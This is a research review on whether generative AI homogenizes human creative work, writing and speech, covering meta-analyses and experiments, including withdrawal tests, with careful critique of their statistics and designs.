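De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that measured how alike people's creative work was. According to Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026), a news account with comments from both researchers, the two searched for studies published from 2022 to early 2026 and included only those that compared people working with generative AI to people working alone. Many of the studies measured similarity with embeddings, and others had experts rate the variety.

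*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a peer-reviewed conference paper, reports that work done with AI was more alike than unaided work. The average effect was 0.334 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. If similarity scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions, a randomly chosen score from work with AI would be higher than one from unaided work about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The result held up when the researchers varied the analysis, and publication bias didn't explain it.

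De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis has a problem similar to the one with pairs, because it includes about three results per study. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration, explains that an experiment may compare several treatment groups with one control group, or score the same work in several ways, and that common methods would count each result as independent evidence. De Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level model, which avoids counting one study as many by separating chance error, differences between results from the same study, and differences between studies.

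An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger loss of diversity, 0.86 standard deviations, alongside a gain of 0.27 in creative performance. Differences in the studies selected or in the units used for the standard deviation could explain part of the gap between 0.86 and 0.334. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

The effect also depends on the task. De Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the experiments into divergent thinking (such as listing uses for a paperclip), idea generation for a defined problem (such as improving public transportation), writing, and visual art. Homogenization was strongest in idea generation, and there was no strong evidence that the other three differed from one another. Perhaps people rely more on the AI's suggestions when a problem requires a specific kind of answer. Part of the difference may also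 come from how the effect is measured. Answers to a narrow question vary less to begin with, so the same absolute shift equals more standard deviations.

In the subset of studies that examined real work, including published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became widespread, there was a small but significant loss of diversity. This makes it less likely that the effect comes only from artificial laboratory tasks. However, the subset is small, and a before-and-after comparison also reflects everything else that changed in those years, such as fashions and the news.

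Comparing users with non-users at one time has a different weakness, because people who choose to use a tool may already differ from those who don't. *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of US grant applications in which scientists who used generative AI tended to propose topics closer to recently funded projects. Scientists with safer projects may have chosen to use AI more. At the National Institutes of Health, proposals with heavy AI use won funding more often and led to slightly more routine papers. If AI did cause the shift, these funding results suggest that individual scientists had little reason to resist it.

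Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, varied what participants were rewarded for. According to Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, a Korean article on this research, people rewarded for being different from others produced more varied writing as a group than people rewarded for quality alone. They copied less of the AI's text and used the AI more selectively, for tasks such as proofreading and expanding ideas. The pooled figure therefore partly reflects what the experiments asked people to aim for.

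Nearly all of this evidence concerns work people did while a tool was helping them. De Rooij and Biskjaer also examined a few studies that gave people new tasks afterward, and found signs that their work stayed more alike, as Liu and colleagues report from a test that took ChatGPT away. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. Their review mostly covers text tools and includes very little on music software, so the figure of 0.334 is a poor guide to the effect of a scale lock.

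## Testing people after the help is withdrawn

In 2024, two teams published studies that tested people on general idea generation after AI help was withdrawn. Both found signs that the effects of the help lasted, but for different kinds of help.

### The steps of a withdrawal test

Suppose a music teacher wants to know whether a term of using the scale lock changes the tunes students later write without it. A full test has six steps, and each rules out a different rival explanation for the result.

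1. Every student writes some tunes without the lock. This baseline shows whether the groups started out alike. It also separates losing a skill from never gaining it. If both groups' tunes average 5 out of 10 at the start, and the lock group still averages 5 at the end while the other group has reached 7, the lock hasn't made anyone worse, but it may have kept them from improving.
2. The teacher splits the class at random. If students chose for themselves, those who struggle to hear wrong notes might be keenest on the lock, which would then get the blame for mistakes they would have made anyway.
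3. One group writes with the lock and the other without it, on the same assignments and for the same time. Extra hours at the keyboard then can't explain a later difference, and neither can boredom with the exercise. The teacher should also check that the lock changed the tunes while it was on, because nobody should expect carry-over from a tool that students ignored.
4. Everyone takes a break. A student who has spent the last hour on the white keys may stay there for ten more minutes because their hands are used to it. A gap of a day or a week gets rid of such short-lived effects, along with tiredness.
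5. Everyone writes new tunes, from a new prompt, with the lock off. New material stops students from recycling tunes they wrote under the lock. Someone has to make sure the lock really is off, and the judges shouldn't know who had used it.
6. Some weeks later, everyone takes a similar test again. A habit that disappears within days matters much less than one that lasts, and a single test can't distinguish them.

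Many experiments on AI help instead use a crossover design, in which everyone works once with the help and once without it, in varying order. Crossovers need fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison, but carry-over from the first session can distort the results of the second. In *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation*, 32 design students worked on the same brief with and without AI, on separate class dates. The researchers acknowledge that students may have reused concepts, keywords or visual strategies from their first session in their second. If those who started with AI brought its ideas into their unaided session, the experiment would understate how much AI changes people's work. Adding a third group that works unaided both times would turn a crossover into a withdrawal test. Researchers could then compare that group's second session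 with the unaided session of people who had used AI first.

Withdrawal tests also need many people. The pooled effect of AI on similarity is about a third of a standard deviation while people are using it, and whatever remains afterward is probably smaller. If each person gets one score, an experiment needs about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about 560 per group for one half as large. With 30 people per group, it can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

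### Five days with ChatGPT

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) included all six steps in *When ChatGPT is gone*. They recruited 61 university students from 31 majors for a week in the laboratory. Every day, the students took the alternative uses test, a standard measure of divergent thinking, in which they had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object such as a pen or a brick. They also worked, with no time limit, on a product problem such as inventing new functions for virtual-reality glasses. On days 2 to 6, a random 31 of the students had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, while the other 30 worked alone. Nobody had help on day 1 or day 7. In a follow-up survey about a month later, which the researchers call day 30, everyone listed uses for a sponge, again without help.

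Two raters, who knew neither the purpose of the study nor who had used ChatGPT, scored each proposed use for novelty and usefulness. Liu and colleagues added up each student's ratings, so a student could score higher with better ideas or more ideas. On day 6, students using ChatGPT averaged a novelty total of 39.8, compared with 14.8 in the control group. On day 7, without ChatGPT, their average fell to 17.6, compared with 13.0 in the control group.

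A simple before-and-after comparison would have been useless, because scores changed sharply even in the control group, whose working conditions stayed the same. Its average novelty total rose from 7.5 on day 1 to 30.8 on day 2, then fell to 13.0 on day 7, evidently because some objects are much easier to be inventive about than others.

The researchers embedded the answers and computed the cosine similarity of pairs. The table shows the results for the alternative uses test and how many different kinds of use each student listed.

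| Measure | Group | Day 1 | Days 2–6 (average) | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Control | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Similarity | ChatGPT on days 2–6 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Kinds of use per student | Control | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Kinds of use per student | ChatGPT on days 2–6 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 5.4 |

The gap in similarity between the groups averaged 0.13 while one group had ChatGPT. It fell to 0.03 the day after that group stopped using it, then rose to 0.06 a month later. Liu and colleagues report that this last gap is statistically significant (p ≤ 0.001) and conclude that homogenization persists after people stop using the tool.

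The figures are much less secure than that p-value suggests, because the researchers say they compared the groups with t-tests and mention no correction for pairs that share a student. If such pairs had a correlation of just 0.1, a result that only just reached p = 0.001 would shrink to about 1.3 standard errors, which chance would produce roughly one time in five. The p-value from the t-tests may have been far below 0.001, so the finding could remain significant in a test that shuffles students rather than pairs.

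The gap was larger after a month than after a day, which is odd because a habit should fade. The follow-up used only one object, a sponge, and similarity within the control group had ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 on days 2 to 6, depending on the object. The sponge may have happened to suit ideas that several students in one group shared. Alternatively, students who had spent a week with ChatGPT may have kept using it in their own time, in which case the later gap would be an effect of continued use.

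Liu and colleagues don't describe any supervision of the follow-up, so students might have used ChatGPT for it, but the novelty ratings make widespread cheating unlikely. On day 6, the novelty total divided by the number of kinds of use was about 4.6 with ChatGPT and 2.6 without it. On day 30, the groups averaged 2.56 and 2.40. If many former users had consulted ChatGPT about the sponge, their ideas would probably have been more novel.

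Length may also explain some of the similarity on day 30, because former ChatGPT users listed about one more kind of use each and longer texts tend to score as more similar. The researchers say they compared "answers", which could mean single ideas or whole lists. But length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same group also listed about one more use on day 1, when its answers were no more alike than the control group's.

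The other measures of similarity had mixed results. Liu and colleagues also counted strings of characters that appeared in more than one answer. The groups barely differed on day 1, but former users shared more of these strings than the control group on days 7 and 30. In the product problem, the index of shared strings on day 7 was 75 for former users and 55 for the control group, yet the two groups' similarity in meaning was almost the same (0.62 and 0.60). Former users may have picked up ChatGPT's phrasing more than its ideas, though longer answers would also share more strings.

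The researchers also plotted the answers to the alternative uses test on a two-dimensional map and measured how much area each group covered. On day 1, before anyone had used ChatGPT, the group that was about to get it covered 0.15. On day 7 both groups covered 0.22, and on day 30 the former users covered 0.15 and the control group 0.23. The gap on day 30 is not clear evidence that ChatGPT narrowed the users' answers, because they had covered the same area before using it.

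Liu and colleagues describe the former users' later answers as AI-like, but their similarity scores compare students with one another, not with ChatGPT. Researchers could test the claim by asking ChatGPT for uses of a sponge and checking whether former users' lists resemble its answers more than the control group's lists do.

### Did the students become less creative?

The students who had used ChatGPT don't seem to have lost any individual creativity. The study's title refers to creativity reverting, meaning that it fell back to the control group's level after five days well above it. Where the two groups' unaided scores differ, the ChatGPT group's are mostly higher.

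The published tables appear to contradict each other about novelty on day 30. One gives averages of 2.40 for the control group and 2.56 for the former users, and the text reports no significant difference. Another has the former users ahead by 3.69 points (p = 0.038), which is larger than either average. Most likely, the averages are per idea and the 3.69 is a difference between totals. Multiplying 2.40 and 2.56 by each group's number of kinds of use gives totals of about 10.2 and 13.8, which differ by 3.6. If so, the former users' ideas were about as novel as the control group's, but they had more of them. They had also listed more on day 1, so ChatGPT may not be the reason.

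Their day-7 novelty total was also higher, but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). Their product ideas were more useful as well (p = 0.021), despite a statement in the text that no measure differed. With this many comparisons, one or two such results could easily arise by chance. The results make it unlikely that five days of using ChatGPT caused a large drop in unaided creativity, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

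The study also includes a small test of judgment. In the laboratory sessions, after listing their uses, students picked the one they thought most creative, and the researchers calculated how far its rating fell below that of the student's best. On day 7, the average shortfall in novelty was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.97 in the control group and 1.03 among former users. But the margin of error is wide, and former users' true shortfall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 smaller than the control group's to about 0.8 larger. A shortfall 0.8 larger would be a serious loss of judgment.

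Students also chose among their own ideas rather than from a common set, and the day-30 follow-up did not test judgment. The evidence on whether former users can still recognize a good idea is limited, but it is more direct than most of the research on similarity.

### Ready-made ideas and strategies for finding them

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, ran two preregistered online experiments, with far more people and far less exposure, to test whether the kind of help people get matters. Some participants got finished ideas or answers from GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. Others got guidance meant to work like coaching, which left them to find the answer themselves.

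In one experiment, 460 people took the alternative uses test on three objects, with two minutes for each. A third had no help. Another third saw seven uses that GPT-4o had suggested for the object, drawn at random from a pool of 20. The rest saw seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a checklist of ways to rethink an object, such as substituting or combining its parts. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a fourth object without help. A language model trained on human ratings scored each idea for originality from 1 to 5.

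In the unaided round, people who had seen strategies were less original than the control group, who had never had help (p = 0.009). Each person's own ideas were also more alike (p = 0.017). They listed about as many ideas as everyone else. People who had seen ready-made ideas didn't differ significantly from the control group in originality or in how alike each person's ideas were.

Kumar and colleagues also report a narrower group range after the strategies. To measure it, they drew seven ideas at random from different people in the same group, computed how different those ideas were, and repeated this 150 times. This is a reasonable way to estimate the average, but the draws reuse the same participants' ideas, so running more of them would make the estimate look more precise without adding evidence. This result is therefore less secure than the one for individual range.

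In the other experiment, 640 people attempted word puzzles with one correct answer, with a minute for each. For example, the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" is "book". For the first three puzzles, one group had no help, another saw GPT-4o's answer, and a third saw words associated with each clue and was encouraged to make the connection themselves. After playing the game Snake for a minute, everyone tried two more puzzles without help.

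The group that saw the answers did best while it had help. On the puzzles without help, the group that had received guidance scored 10.6 percentage points lower than the control group (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). The group that had seen the answers didn't differ significantly from the control group.

The degrees of freedom in the analysis correspond to about 1,260 answers, which suggests the researchers treated each person's two answers as independent. Doing so overstates the precision, but probably not by enough to matter. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.2, the confidence interval would be about 10% wider and would still exclude zero.

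### Why guidance might do worse than answers

In both of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, only the coached group did significantly worse than people who had never had help. These results count against the intuitive assumption that a tool which coaches people must be better for them than one which does the work.

When the researchers compared the two kinds of help directly, the differences weren't statistically significant for originality (p = 0.126), individual range (p = 0.348) or the puzzles (p = 0.064), so the results don't establish that answers are safer than coaching. Seeing the answers might also have done some harm, since the puzzle results imply that the answers group scored about 3 points below the control group, with a margin of error from about 11 points below to 5 above. The coaching group scored about 8 points below the answers group on the puzzles, with a margin of error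 that only just includes zero.

Transfer may explain part of the pattern. An idea for reusing a tire is little help with a shoe, but a strategy such as combining the object with something else applies to both. People who learned the strategies could have kept using them on the new object, and so produced ideas of the same few types. Their unaided ideas did tend to resemble their own earlier ones more than the control group's did, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.052).

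If that is the reason, the result depends partly on the test. Testing people on new material is the right way to find out whether they have changed in general, but it hides any fixation on particular ideas. If the last round had returned to the tire, the people who had seen finished ideas for it might have been the ones who repeated themselves. A designer whose users work on the same project for months should therefore test them on that project as well as a new one.

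Another explanation is that the coached groups got less practice. People with strategies listed fewer ideas than the control group while they had help, perhaps because reading and applying the strategies took time. In the puzzles, GPT-4o came up with the associated words, the step people have to do for themselves once the help stops. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the guidance was also wordier than the answers, so it may have been more tiring or distracting.

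The one-minute break leaves all of these explanations open. The strategies were still fresh in people's minds, and a person trying to remember seven of them has less attention for the object. That interference could be gone within an hour. A short test is also unfair to coaching because people usually need practice before a new technique feels natural, and participants had only six minutes with this one. They might have become less original while learning it and more original afterward. The experiments did not measure lasting harm or benefit.

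Participants also could not talk to the coach. The strategies and associated words appeared as fixed text five seconds into each round, regardless of what the person had already thought of. A human coach, or a chatbot in conversation, could wait for a first attempt and respond to it.

Participants' impressions only partly matched their performance. Those who had seen ready-made ideas found it easier to come up with uses for the last object, but their ideas were no more original than the control group's. Those who had received puzzle guidance found the last puzzles harder and did do worse on them. Their opinion of their creativity also fell more than twice as far as the control group's. Researchers who survey users about whether a tool has helped them think could easily miss a change, or find one that isn't there.

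### How the results fit together

Liu and colleagues found that students' answers remained more alike after they stopped using a chatbot that supplied ideas, while Kumar and colleagues found no lasting similarity after people saw ready-made ideas. These results conflict less than they appear to, because ChatGPT made the students' answers much more alike while they were using it, whereas GPT-4o's lists had no detectable effect on the range of ideas across the group, even in the rounds where people could copy from them.

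The participants in Kumar and colleagues' experiment seem to have largely ignored the lists. GPT-4o's ideas averaged 3.25 for originality, nearly half a point more than the ideas submitted by the people who saw them. Those people saw seven ideas per object and submitted about five, so copying the list would have raised their scores. Either they didn't recognize the better ideas or they wanted to use their own. Since the help barely influenced their work, there was little to carry over. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when people mostly decline a tool's ideas than of what happens when they rely on it every day.

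The meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer found preliminary signs of carry-over, which point weakly in the same direction as Liu and colleagues' result. But their review covers the years in which both experiments above appeared. If it includes them, it partly summarizes the same evidence and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. According to Dolan, the two researchers also compare homogenization with fixation and think it could be larger with AI because so many people see similar suggestions at the same time.

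Concern about lasting effects has grown faster than the evidence for them. Nature's *Bland new world* (2026) reports that researchers worry about AI homogenizing "culture and cognition". Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, distinguish what AI help adds to people's work from what it may take away from their abilities, and draw a comparison with satellite navigation. Their paper is theoretical. It proposes ways to measure such a loss, but it isn't evidence that the loss occurs.

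Researchers running new withdrawal tests will also have trouble finding people who don't already use AI. Dolan describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave verbal creativity tests, including alternative uses, to 102 people and 22 commercial chatbots. The different chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. If habits do carry over from chatbots, members of a control group who use any of them at home may already have picked up similar habits. That would shrink the difference between the groups, and the test would understate the carry-over. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording how much each participant used AI before the baseline and between the baseline and the follow-up, and by checking whether the groups differ more among people who rarely use it.

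## Writing assistants

Most studies of writing assistants compare texts that people wrote with and without help. These comparisons show how strongly a tool steers its users, and whether the words people write themselves change along with the tool's suggestions. Fewer studies examine what people write, say or believe after they stop using the assistant.

### Essays and stories written with help

The early work was on predictive text, which Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos studied in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020). People with a predictive keyboard wrote shorter image captions and used fewer rare words, according to Padmakumar and He's *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023). The keyboard makes ordinary wording easier because people can enter a common word with one tap but have to type a rare one in full.

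Padmakumar and He's experiment used assistants that continue the writer's sentence. They hired 38 freelance writers to write essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students should learn at school. Pressing Tab brought up five possible continuations. Writers had to ask for them at least five times per essay but could reject them all. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, in random order. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, which tends to make a model's output less varied.

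The writers used both models about equally, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text. But only InstructGPT made the essays more alike. On a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, the main points of different writers' essays scored 0.154 when people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. InstructGPT's five continuations also overlapped more with one another than GPT-3's five did (0.20 against 0.11), so writers had less variety to choose from.

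The software logged every keystroke, which let Padmakumar and He separate the writers' words from the model's. The writers' own five-word phrases were as varied with either model as without one. The repetition came from InstructGPT's text, which often echoed the essay question. The phrase "selfish to pursue risky sports" appeared 11 times in the 100 essays written with InstructGPT. The writers' own main points were also no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3.

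This is reassuring because it suggests that removing the machine's text would restore most of the lost variety. But it covers only one essay at a time, and Padmakumar and He warn that repeated use might have a different effect. Their data could provide a small test of what happens when the help is withdrawn. In a writer's first session, the solo essay sometimes came before any help and sometimes after it. Comparing these two groups of solo essays would show whether any effect of the help carried over within the hour.

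Writing assistants can also suggest ideas before the user starts writing. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%. The usefulness rating included whether the story could become a book.

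The ideas mainly helped writers who had done poorly on a test in which people list ten words as different from each other as possible, while high scorers gained almost nothing.

Stories by people with access to AI ideas were also closer to the average story in their group. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. Each increase is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among unaided stories. Access to more ideas didn't noticeably protect variety. People who could have five asked for about two and a half on average, and all of the ideas came from the same model.

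No one in this experiment wrote a second story without help. Such a test would have been more informative about the weaker writers, who gained the most, because it could have shown whether they had learned something about plotting or only borrowed a plot.

### Suggestions from another culture

A tool can also bring different groups of writers closer to a single norm. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English. Three were about their favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five participants, chosen at random, saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words that worked much like Gmail's.

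Participants accepted only 12.3% of these suggestions and dismissed most of the others within half a second. Even so, accepted text made up 53% of the average Indian piece and 42% of the average American one. A low acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that a tool has little influence.

The average cosine similarity between an Indian and an American piece on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Agarwal and colleagues tested this rise as if all 6,960 pairs were independent. If pairs that share a writer had a correlation of 0.1, the rise would be about 7 standard errors instead of about 18, still far more than chance would produce.

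It is less certain that the writing moved toward the American style in particular. Indian writers with suggestions came closer to unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans with suggestions came closer to unaided Indians by 0.12. The difference between these figures is only about 1.5 standard errors after the same correction.

Other results better support the direction of the effect. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. The suggestions raised the proportion of distinct words in the Indian pieces to the American level but left the American pieces unchanged. Unaided pieces about Diwali often described the religious context and rituals of worship, while those written with suggestions leaned toward sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

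There is little sign that people changed their minds about what they liked. Three Indian participants with suggestions named sushi as a favorite food and none without suggestions did, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Christmas was the favorite festival of 12.5% of Indian participants without suggestions and 13.9% of those with them.

The leave-request emails are more informative because they don't mention foods or festivals that would reveal the writer's country. A program that guessed each writer's country was right for 82.9% of emails written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them. Since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian, always guessing "India" would have been right 55% of the time. The sample was small, but the cues the program relied on had largely disappeared from the emails written with suggestions.

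Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence. A grammar checker found similar drops in errors in both countries, and the drop among Indian writers wasn't statistically significant.

All of these effects appeared in text written while the suggestions were on. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether an Indian employee who has accepted such suggestions for years also writes a more American email without them.

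### Letting a model write or correct the draft

People can hand over as much of the work to a chatbot as they like. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini. About half of these 55 let it write little or none of the text, while the other 27 used it heavily.

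The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy chatbot users than in the group without a chatbot. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with the result. But they chose to use the chatbot heavily, and people with no strong view about money and happiness may be the most willing to let a chatbot write for them. Only a comparison of all 55 people who had access to the chatbot with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, because access was randomly assigned.

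A second part of the study avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received an expert's comments and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three commercial language models. The models changed the essays more than the students had, and in similar ways, whereas the students' changes varied. The models' versions also fell outside the range of the students' drafts and revisions.

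Inoshita and colleagues found a similar pattern when a model rewrote student essays. The structure of the rewrites became more like that of essays written entirely by AI, but it also changed in ways that don't match the difference between human and AI writing. Neither set of rewrites had simply converged on typical student writing.

The models still changed the meaning of essays when Abdulhai and colleagues asked them to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America wasn't ready for them. The edited version reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps". The models had also received an expert's comments, which could have prompted some changes of content. But the comments can't be the whole explanation, because the models changed the essays' emotional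 tone even more without them.

Language models asked for minimal edits to students' essays removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns and increased the number of adjectives by 40% to 87%. When the students revised their own essays, such shifts were typically under 5%. A user who asks a language model for a light correction may therefore get something closer to suggestion-based help, with new wording to accept or reject.

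An ordinary spelling corrector has much less influence over what people write than an assistant that suggests phrases. If it silently replaces misspelled words, writers may come to depend on it and make more spelling mistakes when they write by hand, but it doesn't steer them toward any particular phrase or opinion. A corrector that only underlines misspelled words should do less harm, because writers have to fix the words themselves.

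Neither the grammar-only edits nor Agarwal and colleagues' error counts can test this, because nobody measured how the writers later wrote without correction. A teacher could test it by randomly assigning students to silent correction, underlining or no help for a school term, then dictating the same passage for all of them to write on paper.

### Writing alone after using ChatGPT

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to test writers after taking ChatGPT away. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 without tools. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp and estimated connectivity, meaning how closely the signals at different points were related. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools, and those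 who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The four sessions spanned four months.

During the first three sessions, ChatGPT users had the weakest brain connectivity, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them. Essays within each group used similar phrases, topics and names. When the ChatGPT users later wrote without assistance, they showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a sign of under-engagement. They describe the downside of relying on the tool as an accumulating "cognitive debt".

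Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists warned against reading too much into the small experiment. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) detail the objections in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That standard is strict, and about 100 people would give the more usual 80% chance. The study had 54, which gives a roughly even chance, and only a third as many took part in the fourth session.

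The fourth session also lacked the comparison group that a withdrawal test needs. Every participant changed conditions, so no group wrote without a tool both before and after the switch. Participants also wrote on topics they had seen before. As Stanković and colleagues point out, this familiarity could itself have changed their brain activity, and a group that kept the same tool on a familiar topic would have shown by how much.

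Reporting problems make the results even harder to use. The paper says in one place that former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the group that had just started using ChatGPT, and in another it says the reverse. Stanković and colleagues also couldn't establish how the researchers had corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings. The main pattern isn't uniform either. By one count, ChatGPT users had more significant connections than unaided writers in the beta band, one of the frequency ranges studied.

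Even if this finding were sound, we could infer little from it about range or judgment. Connectivity can fall because people's attention shifts, they change strategy or they are less motivated. An experienced writer may need less effort than a beginner to produce a better essay. The fourth session's results justify a larger test, but they are very weak evidence that ChatGPT users became worse at writing alone.

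Lira and colleagues (2025) found that people who practiced with AI examples later wrote better letters without help. This is important contrary evidence because it concerns the quality of unaided writing, which brain recordings can't measure. It also fits how people have long learned to write letters, by studying good ones.

Letters could improve and still become more alike if everyone learned from examples with the same opening and order of points. The result also depends on how people use the help. Someone who studies an example during practice can learn a form to use again, but accepting a suggestion to finish an email may teach them nothing.

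### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

A writer can paste a word that chatbots use often into a document without adopting it into their own vocabulary, which is much harder to do in live conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore looked for such words in podcasts. Their study has since grown to cover 824,634 episodes of unscripted talk from 2017 to April 2026.

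They first had GPT models edit thousands of human-written texts to see which words the models tended to add. "Delve" ranked at or near the top. They then measured the share of each month's episodes that contained each word. To estimate how common a word would have been without ChatGPT, they combined the figures for other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The table gives the use of "delve" relative to that estimate.

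| Type of podcast | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | In the last months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample across all subjects | 9% above | 35% below |

The early rise was clearest in science and technology, where the 95% confidence interval was 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words that the GPT models favored most, 28 became more common in these podcasts and 8 became less common. Thirteen of the increases and two of the decreases were too large to put down to chance. When Yakura and colleagues moved the assumed starting date to well before ChatGPT's release, the general rise disappeared.

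The recordings don't show who used ChatGPT. A podcast host might pick up "delve" from a chatbot, from an article someone else wrote with one, or from a guest. Because people who don't use ChatGPT can still pick up its vocabulary, comparing users with non-users could miss much of its influence. Asking podcasters whether they use it wouldn't fully solve the problem, since people who already like formal vocabulary may also be more likely to use ChatGPT.

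Speakers' use of "delve" later fell below its old level, which suggests that people began to avoid the word after it became known as a sign of AI writing. Hearing it less often should only have returned its use to the old level. Newer GPT models also use it less. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT becomes less reliable over time. But people seem able to stop using a borrowed word once they recognize it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which have attracted less attention, stayed more common than before.

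Speakers came to share more vocabulary with ChatGPT, but these results don't show that their speech became less varied. The words ChatGPT tends to avoid did not become rarer, and adopting a once-uncommon word can add to a speaker's range.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the effect of exposure from people's existing preferences. A chatbot described pictures to 496 native English speakers, who had to identify each picture and then describe it aloud. For each of several objects or actions, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described nine new pictures without the chatbot.

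During the game, people used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other word 17% of the time. Afterward, with new pictures and no chatbot, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23%. When they had to choose between the two, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

This is good evidence that the chatbot's words carry over, but only for a very short time. Yakura and colleagues describe the words as entrenched, which is a strong term for an effect they measured three minutes later. The task had also barely changed. Participants were describing the new pictures for an imagined future player, so they may have kept the chatbot's labels as conventions of the game. If so, they were repeating the labels in the same situation and might return to their usual words outside it.

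People also adopt each other's words in conversation, to about the same degree. A chatbot differs mainly in how many people it talks to. In the experiment, different participants learned different synonyms, so the group as a whole didn't necessarily become more alike. If everyone had instead heard the same synonym, and it had been as common as the alternative beforehand, about 72% of later descriptions that used either word would contain the chatbot's. The effective number of options, measured by entropy, would fall from 2 to about 1.8.

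### Opinions that come with the suggestions

A suggested sentence can supply an opinion as well as wording. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people in the United States write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions that made it favor one side.

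Participants whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for it in any given sentence. In a survey afterward, 45% of them said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The assistant that criticized social media produced a shift of similar size in the opposite direction.

Convenience explains part of the effect on the posts. People who finished in under 160 seconds moved further toward the assistant's side than those who took four to six minutes (0.38 versus 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1). But the slower group still moved, though they had ample time to write five sentences. Most people also did much of the writing themselves. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

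Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the assistant's suggestions noticed that they were one-sided, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. This makes the influence harder to correct than the popularity of "delve", which anyone can recognize once they know about it.

Jakesch and colleagues could not establish why the survey answers changed. Some people may have read an argument they hadn't considered. If that were the main reason, though, the posts should have moved gradually toward the assistant's side, but they leaned that way from the first sentence. Self-perception is another possible reason. People who had just written that social media brings communities together may have concluded that they believed it.

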